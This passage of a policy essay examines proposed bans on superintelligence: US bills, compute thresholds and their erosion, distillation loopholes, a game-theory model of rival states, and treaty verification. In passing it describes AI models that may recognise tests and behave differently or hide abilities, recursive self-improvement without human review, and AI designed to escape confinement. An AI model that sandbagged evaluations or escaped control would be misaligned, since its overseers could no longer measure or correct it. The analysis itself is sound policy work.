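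The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He did not oppose all restraint, since earlier in September he had called for a verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping. The objections from Marcus and the ITIF, described in earlier sections, went further.

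The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Fortune thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If the bill doesn't pass before that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Other ways to draw the line

A future bill could define the banned systems differently, by the outcome they might cause, by their measured abilities, or by what their developers are trying to build. Or it could ban a way of doing research and avoid defining superintelligence at all.

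| Where the line falls | What it misses | What it wrongly catches | Whether it works before training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Dangerous systems that seem harmless | Harmless systems that a regulator fears | Only as a forecast |
| Measured capability | Systems that hide abilities or gain them later | Systems that do well on tests but pose little danger | Only as a forecast |
| Developer's intent | Superintelligence that someone builds by accident | Modest projects with ambitious names | Yes |
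| Conduct | Superintelligence that people build without much help from AI | Routine automation in AI research | Yes, if inspectors can see the research |

The second part of the Sanders–Casar bill's definition relies on an outcome, covering AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. MIRI's draft treaty does something similar. This approach names exactly what people want to prevent. But regulators who shared Yudkowsky's views would apply such a test to almost any superhuman general-purpose system, while those who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor might never apply it. The sponsors' summary also includes "undermining the U.S. government", which a chatbot that wrote effective propaganda could arguably do.

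*Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, criticizes campaigners for proposing to ban a technology linked to extinction without a workable definition of its precursors. The lawyer prefers the European Union's definition of systemic risk, which refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety or society as a whole, because it lets a regulator act before any harm occurs. That definition works reasonably well in the EU's AI Act because the consequence is extra duties for the developer. A ban would need a firmer basis, since a developer could lose its whole product by mistake. The lawyer also thinks a fixed limit on computing power would be easier to apply than a ban on AI that risks extinction, though companies could find ways around it.

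Measuring capabilities would give developers a clearer target. Hawley's bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a program to test advanced AI, and companies that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), counts a company taking steps to begin training as a developer. The government could therefore get involved before a model existed, though it would have nothing to test yet.

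Tests have weaknesses besides their timing. A company that faced a ban at a score of 80 would have a strong reason to produce a model that scored 79, and the model might do better once users gave it new tools. Some models may also recognize a test and behave differently. Tests also become less useful as AI improves. METR titled its November 20 report "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". If only a task that takes an expert several days can challenge a model, testers need much more time and money to measure how well people do on it for comparison.

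The developer's intent is easier to establish before training, because prosecutors could use business plans, job advertisements and presentations to investors. A rule based on intent would be simple to apply to companies that openly say they want to build superintelligence, but they would probably stop saying so once it became a crime. Microsoft used the phrase "medical superintelligence" for a system that diagnoses patients, so a rule based on stated aims could also catch a fairly modest product. A larger problem is that an intent rule would miss a company that built superintelligence while sincerely trying to build something else. MIRI's draft closes this gap by presuming intent when a developer trains above the draft's limits without permission, but the ban then depends mainly on the training limit.

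### Restricting what AI can reach

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that a system's effect on the world depends on what it knows and what it can do, as well as on its intelligence. He would restrict its access to dangerous information and its power to act rather than limit its intelligence. For example, he would require separate authorization for risky actions.

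He supports this with a simple model of research. An agent chooses between ideas, of which a fraction *r* are worth testing. With probability *β*, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best idea, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive idea is

*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*

If one idea in ten is productive, an agent with *β* = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with *β* = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time. The smarter agent makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. The ratio rises as productive ideas become rarer, but it cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, because both agents take the same time to run each test.

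In Luuk's simulation of purely digital work, the smarter agent was 8.6 times as fast when nothing delayed it, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required slow authorization. Very intelligent agents lose more from such delays because they waste so little time elsewhere.

The limit of 9 depends on how Luuk defines intelligence. His smarter agent chooses better ideas from the same pool, but it can't invent a quicker test or a better kind of idea, and those abilities are much of what people expect from a superintelligence. Even so, a government could adopt his restrictions without deciding what counts as superintelligent. For instance, it could forbid companies from connecting any AI to the controls of a power grid. He accepts that the protection is weakest in digital fields, where tests are quick. AI research is largely digital, so his approach leaves a gap in the area that most worries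 supporters of a ban.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

Casar has since moved toward a narrower bill to address this gap. The day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would stop recursive self-improvement from continuing until people had better control of the situation. He called the bill a priority for the next Congress and thought it might attract Republican votes, according to Reason. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the September bill.

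Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a similar measure, the Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would make it a crime to build AI that improves itself until the federal government has safeguards in place, Stan (2026) reported on September 29 in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes this temporary ban as one part of a wider set of rules for the industry.

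A ban on conduct has a real advantage, because inspectors can look at how a company does its research before the next model exists. They also don't have to predict how capable that model will be. But legislators would have to decide which kinds of research to forbid. Consider four practices at an AI company:

1. An engineer asks a model to fix an error in the code that trains its successor.
2. A program automatically tries a thousand training settings and keeps the best one.
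3. A model proposes experiments, runs them and recommends a design, which a person approves.
4. A model designs and trains its successor, which then does the same, and nobody reviews the work.

The first practice is ordinary programming, and developers were doing the second long before chatbots could write code. The fourth is clearly recursive self-improvement. A law that forbade all four would stop most current AI research, including work on narrow models such as cancer-imaging software, which a hospital team may tune with an automatic search. If the law forbade only the fourth, a company could comply by having an employee click "approve" at the end of each round.

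Legislators would therefore have to decide whether the ban covers practices like the third, which probably resembles much of the work that Anthropic says Claude leads. They could require the person to understand the design well enough to explain it. This is close to what Amodei wants when he objects to AI building its successors without human understanding. An inspector could test this by questioning the staff. The test would get harder to pass as designs became more complicated, and supporters of the ban would consider it an advantage that companies would at some point have to choose between slowing down and giving up on understanding their own models.

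The law would also have to cover a company's internal use of its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes a company that develops a model better than its top researchers and has a tremendous incentive to automate their work. It could do this without releasing the model. Hawley's bill defines deployment as giving people access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a ban on deployment that borrowed his definition would miss the most important case. The Sanders–Casar bill also covers internal deployment, and Casar would be wise to keep that provision in the shorter version.

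Even a well-drafted ban on recursive self-improvement wouldn't forbid superintelligence. People could still build it by training larger models and finding better algorithms themselves, though this would probably take longer and give governments more warning. The ban would interfere with ordinary AI much less than the September bill would, since companies could keep selling models that had the listed traits and could train better ones. Congress could also exempt the hospital team by applying the ban only to developers of the largest models, but it would then need a measure of size, usually training compute.

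## Whether limits on computing power and research can separate the two

Most proposals measure a model's scale by its training compute because developers can estimate this before training begins. Training compute depends mainly on the model's number of parameters and the amount of data it will learn from, so a regulator can refuse a training run based on the developer's plan.

Training compute also depends on scarce equipment. Anyone can copy software and send it across a border at almost no cost, as Aguirre points out, but frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia and a few other companies design these chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them, and only ASML makes the machines that etch them. Aguirre compares the chips to enriched uranium but thinks they are easier to control, because manufacturers can build in locks like those that let a phone company disable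 a stolen phone.

He also admits that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A rough proxy is good enough to decide which companies must file a report, but a ban meant to spare most AI needs a more accurate one.

### Where the limits fall

The thresholds in current law trigger duties rather than bans. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), Britain's emerging code of practice uses similar benchmarks without the force of law.

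To stop AI from becoming too powerful, Aguirre would ban models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than any developer had used when he wrote in March 2025. He would also limit how fast a system can run to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Companies would have to report systems that exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ operations a second in use.

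Scher and colleagues set their ban on new models a thousand times lower than Aguirre's.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What falls at this level |
| --- | --- |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues would start requiring approval |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues would ban training new models |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 |
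| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's extra duties begin, and Aguirre would start requiring reports |
| 10²⁶ | The revoked US order required reports |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre would ban training |

All three models in the table exceed Scher and colleagues' limit, but a company could use 200 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120B took and stay within Aguirre's cap.

The difference reflects what each proposal is meant to prevent. Aguirre's caps are a backstop against superintelligence, and he relies on liability and licensing for less capable systems. He accepts that a compute cap probably wouldn't prevent a dangerous AGI unless the cap was quite low. Scher and colleagues need a low cap because they want to stop development before AGI.

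Aguirre's cap might affect companies fairly soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company at a tenth of the cap would reach it in about 17 months.

### How a threshold erodes

A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

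Consider a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. A year from now, a developer could match it with about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and a year after that with about 1.1 × 10²³. The requirement will have fallen a hundredfold, to the point where the draft treaty no longer requires approval, after *t* years, where

3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2

After that, anyone could lawfully train the model without telling the authorities.

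Models like DeepSeek-R1 would become lawful to train much sooner. R1 took four times as much compute as the ban allows, and a fourfold improvement takes about 15 months at this rate. R1 came out in January 2025, so by spring 2026 a developer might have been able to train an equally capable model within the limit. The developer would still have needed approval and could have used only techniques on an official list.

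The threefold estimate may be too low for recent models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It found that the compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results were combined.

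| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a 10²⁴ FLOP model to need only 10²² |
| --- | --- |
| Twofold | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years |

MIRI's approach is the most relevant to a regulator, because a threshold fails as soon as developers can build a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold. But it relies on test scores, and Epoch AI warns that developers can train models to do well on tests without making them equally good at real work. The highest estimates may therefore overstate how quickly the computing power needed for dangerous abilities is falling.

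There is also evidence that progress would slow under a cap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main improvements on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They attribute most of the rest to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help large models much more than small ones.

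If they are right, much of the measured progress came from training larger models, which a cap would prevent. Epoch AI calculates that their results imply a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the hundredfold fall would take 5.7 years instead of 4.2. This is a big extrapolation, since the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP. The experiments also didn't measure the gains from better data or from training after the initial stage.

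Advocates of caps would lower them as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given capability. Aguirre would let an international agency do this. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, his cap would have to fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP in about 6.3 years to keep blocking the same capabilities. If it improved tenfold a year, the cap would have to fall that far in three years. His limit on superintelligence would then be as low as the limit Scher and colleagues would start with to halt frontier development.

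The two policies would still differ. Models just under Aguirre's lowered cap would be as capable as models just under the original one, because they would use better algorithms. But regulators would have to supervise much smaller training runs, and probably many more companies. Aguirre acknowledges that compute may eventually become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on risk or capability, which are hard to define.

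### What sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues' draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer uses half of that capacity, which is realistic but optimistic, the 16 chips together perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

A cluster of this size would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate half these times because they assume the chips do less precise arithmetic at twice the speed. On either assumption, the cluster's owner could secretly train a model that needed approval, but would need years to finish one that was banned.

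Better algorithms would weaken this protection too. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after 4.2 years 16 chips could produce in two weeks what takes them four years today. To prevent this, governments would have to cut the number of unmonitored chips at the same rate, from 16 to about five after one year and to one after two and a half.

Faster hardware makes the problem slightly worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary consumer computers if these became powerful enough to be dangerous, and think it would be wrong to try.

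Another way around the limit is to combine many small clusters. If a hundred groups with 16 chips each could work together perfectly, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. The draft forbids this, and training across separate sites is harder because the connections between them are slow. But AI companies keep publishing better ways to do it, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, a co-author of the draft treaty, and not the Matthew Barnett who worried about an indefinite pause.)

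### Why a cap on chips might not be enough

These calculations are the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs and about entirely different kinds of AI that might need far fewer chips.

A cap on compute alone might slow research, because researchers need chips for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which research progress depends on compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. But the model excludes the possibility that most worries supporters of a halt, which is that AI will speed up its own development without more compute.

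Past research suggests that a cap on computing power alone would leave much room for progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under an hour and a half.

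The study probably underestimates how much compute researchers need. It counts only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work confirming that a method helped larger models. Compute requirements are also growing, and if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A cap might therefore slow future research much more than it would have slowed past research. But researchers with fewer chips would have a reason to look for methods that need less compute, and those methods would weaken a cap the most.

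### What research the draft would forbid

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into:

- ways to make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or much cheaper to train
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. It could extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as AI modeled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

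Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. The government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case. The Act shows that governments have restricted research before. But designing a hydrogen bomb has few peaceful uses, whereas hospitals, carmakers and weather forecasters use many of the same methods as chatbot developers.

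Aguirre would forbid a few intrinsically dangerous kinds of AI development, such as systems that can improve themselves autonomously or are designed to escape confinement. He doesn't propose restricting research into algorithms generally, so research on narrow AI would be almost untouched, but the gradual algorithmic improvements that weaken his caps on computing power would also continue. Barnett argues in his 2026 paper that governments would need to restrict at least some research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

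Barnett also acknowledges that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research. By late 2026, AI was already doing a substantial part of it. Officials might persuade scientists to change fields, but they would also have to find out what companies were using their models to research.

### Whether narrow AI research could be spared

The draft exempts research on particular applications if it doesn't advance AI's general abilities. This exemption is easy to apply to some projects. For example, a hospital that collects better-labeled cancer scans can improve its diagnostic software without helping anyone build a chatbot.

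The distinction is much harder to apply to research on methods. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, a fairly narrow task. An official who reviewed the paper that year could reasonably have approved it as an application, but transformers later became the basis of nearly all chatbots. AlphaFold 2 also relies on attention, the transformer's central mechanism.

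Suppose a biologist finds a way for a model to process very long DNA sequences with less computing power. The same method might let a chatbot read very long documents. If officials judge the research by its purpose, they will approve it and weaken the cap, but judging it by its possible effects could lead them to restrict a large part of machine learning.

The draft partly solves this problem by allowing officials to let the biologist continue under monitoring. The biologist could then use the discovery to study disease but might not be able to publish the method, which would make it harder for other scientists to check the work or build on it. Narrow AI would still advance under such a system, but more slowly than it does now.

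The restrictions on chips would affect narrow AI even more directly, because a chip can't be made more efficient only for cancer imaging. Scher and colleagues hope the research ban would do negligible harm outside AI but accept that it might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". A frontier halt could therefore allow every existing narrow application and still hold back future ones.

### Computation at the time of use

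Training compute excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models can solve harder problems by working on them for longer, and developers can run a model many times and choose the best answer. Ansari argues that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses these techniques. None of the three regimes he compares places any obligation on computation at the time of use.

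*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes inference scaling, which means using more computation when running a model, as a threat to the whole approach of regulating by training compute. But it notes that many inference scaling techniques stop helping after a certain point. A model like GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation.

Aguirre's speed cap is meant to address this problem. His definition also covers groups of agents, because it counts all the computation that could have affected an answer. If a thousand agents shared their work, the regulator would add up their computation and treat them as one system.

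But the cap allows very large groups of model copies to run together. If one copy needs eight H100s, a company could run about 12,500 without exceeding the cap. The OpenAI incident that worried Sanders and Casar involved more than 1,000 agents. A speed cap low enough to prevent large-scale automated research might also restrict popular chatbots, unless regulators could reliably treat separate conversations as separate systems.

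Barnett's 2026 paper gives a different reply, that if a model becomes dangerous only with a huge amount of computation, its owner will need a large data center, which inspectors would already be monitoring. Such monitoring doesn't help with a model that is dangerous on a few chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it.

### Further training and distillation

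A company can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one. Scher and colleagues' draft limits this to 10²³ FLOP, which is less than it allows for training a new model. That limit is 2.5% of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-R1. Anyone who added more than 10²² FLOP would need approval.

These limits might still allow large improvements. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the extra training that teaches a model to reason for longer can take very little compute. Someone with 16 H100s could train a downloaded model this way for two weeks without using enough compute to require approval.

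Distillation is another way to save compute. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives it many of the same abilities. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with only 3% of its training compute. If a developer could distill DeepSeek-R1 equally well, training the smaller model would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban new models. The model would still need approval, which inspectors could refuse if they recognized where the training data came from.

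Aguirre would close this gap by adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total. This is a sensible rule, but it could be hard to enforce. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies don't always disclose the compute they use or even track it. A developer that had copied a rival's answers would also have a strong reason to hide the copying.

The rule could also cover some harmless products. Suppose a hospital distilled a chatbot that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train into a small program for sorting patient messages. The program might run on a laptop, but the hospital would have to report it as one of the largest AI systems in the world. The hospital could still avoid strict liability under Aguirre's plan by showing that the program was narrow.

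### Large narrow models

Most narrow models are too small for any of these limits to affect them. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Even if GPT-4 used 10²⁶ FLOP, which is probably an overestimate, AlphaFold would have used only about 10²¹, a tenth of the amount at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

The harder cases are models that do one job but need a lot of general knowledge to do it well. Aguirre gives self-driving cars as an example. A driving system has to cope with road workers' hand signals, fallen furniture and children chasing a ball, so its developer might want to train it on a very wide range of material. His caps would apply to such a model as they would to a chatbot. They are high enough that this is unlikely to matter at first, but it could matter later if regulators lowered them.

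The proposal by Scher and colleagues would need its exemptions much sooner, and companies might abuse them. A carmaker could get permission to train a driving model with 10²⁵ FLOP and produce something close to a general-purpose model. Inspectors would see the training code and data in advance and could object to thousands of law textbooks. They would have a harder time objecting to millions of hours of video with spoken commentary, which could make the car safer but also teach the model a lot about the rest of the world.

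## Whether rival states would keep to a ban

Limits on chips and training work only in countries that enforce them. Critics of every kind of pause object that if one country stops, a rival that doesn't will take the lead.

President Trump made this objection at the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026. He told delegates that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China, according to Fox News reporting in Stan (2026), *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. He also rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

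Trump used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. He announced in the same speech that US government documents would use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence". A treaty banning "super intelligence" in that sense would cover chatbots and programs that read cancer scans, so negotiators would have to agree on a definition before they could discuss much else.

The American Enterprise Institute had raised the same objection to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, in a passage quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The institute noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. It warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

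Supporters of a halt largely accept this point about stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a global agreement, and even the Sanders–Casar bill would commit the United States to seeking one. The harder question is whether a rival would sign such an agreement and keep to it.

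### A model of two rivals

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, have a stake in this conclusion because they belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement. Readers can still check the algebra for themselves.

In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Pausing means stopping for long enough to make superintelligence as safe as possible, and one of the states still builds it in the end. Four variables determine which choice is better:

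- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which is worth 1. If *C* is 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Both states suffer it, whoever caused it.
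- Uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is high, a lead or a burst of speed does less to improve a state's chances.

Roussel and colleagues assume a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses has none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often around 5% but who give higher odds to a broader set of disasters. The 15% is a reasonable guess, but someone else could easily get 5% or 30% from the same surveys.

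The model has four possible outcomes:

- In Preemption, both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- In Trust, each state would pause if it expected the other to, and race if it didn't.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and σ is 0.1, which is one of the settings in the paper. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them races instead, its chance rises to about 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. A formula in the paper's appendix gives the value of *C* at which a state should pause if its rival pauses. Writing *r* for the risk from racing and *P* for the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it is

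*C* ≥ (*W* / *r*) × (1 − exp(−*r* / σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

With these numbers, the right-hand side is (1 / 0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. Each state should therefore match its rival's pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Anyone who expects loss of control to mean extinction would presumably put *C* much higher than 1.6.

Pausing while the rival races is much less attractive, because the state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning and still suffers if the rival loses control. The threshold for this case, calculated with a second formula, is about 8.9. The table compares these results with those for a state far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

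| Outcome | Evenly matched states | One state far ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | Never | *C* between 1.4 and 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

In the critics' scenario, Subversion, a responsible leader stops and a rival overtakes it. On these numbers, that requires a large lead and a rival that doesn't think a catastrophe would be much worse than losing. Evenly matched states are more likely to face a problem of trust, which diplomats can help reduce.

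A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for evenly matched states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A government could try to reduce the advantage by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence, but its rival would have to believe the promise. More uncertainty also helps, because states have less reason to rush when rushing is less likely to decide the result. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

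### Testing the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is that both states view the danger the same way. Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). At the UN, he compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, but added that "we have to be careful" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

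If a leader thinks racing carries a 1% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, but expects it to improve the country's chances just as much, the leader's threshold for matching a rival's pause rises from 1.6 to about 38. The paper's formula would give only 3.8, because in it a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. That makes sense for a country that takes precautions that slow it down, but not for a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary and the precautions are a waste of time.

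Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium at present, but argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Most of this shows that experts, voters and some governments are worried, but it is weaker evidence about the United States and China, whose choices matter most. Roytburg reports that when more than 20 mostly European leaders called for binding safety measures in September 2026, neither country supported them.

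A moratorium is harder with more states. Under the same formula, the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.5 with three evenly matched states and to 3.7 with ten. Each state starts with a smaller chance of winning, so it has more to gain by breaking away. A two-state model may be a fair approximation while the United States and China are so far ahead, but a halt lasting decades would give other countries time to catch up.

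Governments also have more than two choices. They could continue AI development under stricter safety rules, which is roughly what Amodei means by pacing. Roussel and colleagues expect this to be the best choice in some circumstances, but they can't determine from their model when it would be. The model also leaves out the benefits of ordinary AI. States would lose many of the future benefits under a frontier halt, so the thresholds above apply better to a superintelligence-only ban.

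Finally, states in the model choose only once and cannot detect cheating, but inspectors are easy to add. Suppose two evenly matched states have agreed to pause, one secretly starts racing, and inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering it early enough for the other to race on equal terms. The threshold then falls from 1.6 to about 0.4. If that chance is above about 72%, neither state gains by cheating even when *C* is zero, because the cheater would probably end up in a risky race instead of winning easily. But a leader who sees only a 1% risk, and sets *C* at zero, would be deterred only by a 98% chance of discovery.

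### How inspectors would catch a cheat

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supports the United States' and China's own efforts to check what the other is doing, so neither has to trust the other or rely entirely on an international agency. The process has five main parts.

To locate existing chips, intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, mandatory reports from owners, public information and electricity data. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from anyone watching the power grid. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a fast home charger for an electric car uses. Electricity records are therefore a good way to find large data centers but nearly useless for finding small clusters.

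Tracking new chips is easier because few factories make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and check that it arrives at a monitored data center. Chips sold before tracking began would still be missing from the records.

Inspectors would check whether the chips in data centers are serving users or training a new model. At first they would need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices built into the chips could later do much of this checking, so that owners would face fewer visits and could use their chips for more purposes.

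Network traffic is one clue that a data center is training a large model, because chips training a model together have to exchange data constantly. But it isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers, and much of that work looks like an ordinary chatbot serving customers. An inspector might need to see the software as well as the traffic, which raises the risk of exposing trade secrets.

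**Interviewing researchers.** Satellites and electricity meters may not detect research into better algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews to find it. Inspectors could ask researchers what they are working on and check their answers against computer records and what their colleagues say. They could also look for well-known researchers who have suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, and correctly suspected that the United States was working on a bomb. Interviews are much less useful if a government official sits in the room or coaches the researchers beforehand.

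Whistleblowers inside a secret project can reveal things that no inspector would think to ask about. But they may be breaking the law at home, and a government already cheating on a treaty has little reason to keep a promise not to punish them. Serious protection would have to come from other countries, which could, for example, provide a secure way to contact inspectors and guarantee asylum for their families.

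Members also have to respond when they detect a violation. Scher and colleagues suggest sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project. Sanctions might work against a small country that depends on imported chips. Disrupting a secret project in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, so the two most important members would be the hardest to punish.

### Which pause is easier to verify

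Suppose an American company begins a training run ten times as large as any before it. Under a frontier halt, Chinese inspectors would only have to measure the run to know that it broke the rules. Under a superintelligence-only ban, they would have to judge what the finished model might be able to do. The company might say, truthfully, that it was building a better chatbot, but China could still suspect the United States of breaking the agreement and start a similar run of its own.

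Each government would have a reason to interpret the rules generously for its own companies and strictly for its rival's. The resulting disputes could end a narrow ban even if neither side intended to cheat.

A ban on superintelligence alone would leave inspectors less time to investigate suspected violations than a halt to frontier AI development would. Arms-control specialists use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to build a forbidden weapon after deciding to break a treaty. Under a superintelligence-only ban, rival states would keep improving their models and building data centers, so the breakout time would probably shrink every year. A frontier halt would keep them further away from superintelligence.

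Governments would give up more by joining the frontier halt, so they would have more reason to refuse, cheat or leave. Checking compliance would also take some judgment, because inspectors would now have to look for AI research done by existing models.

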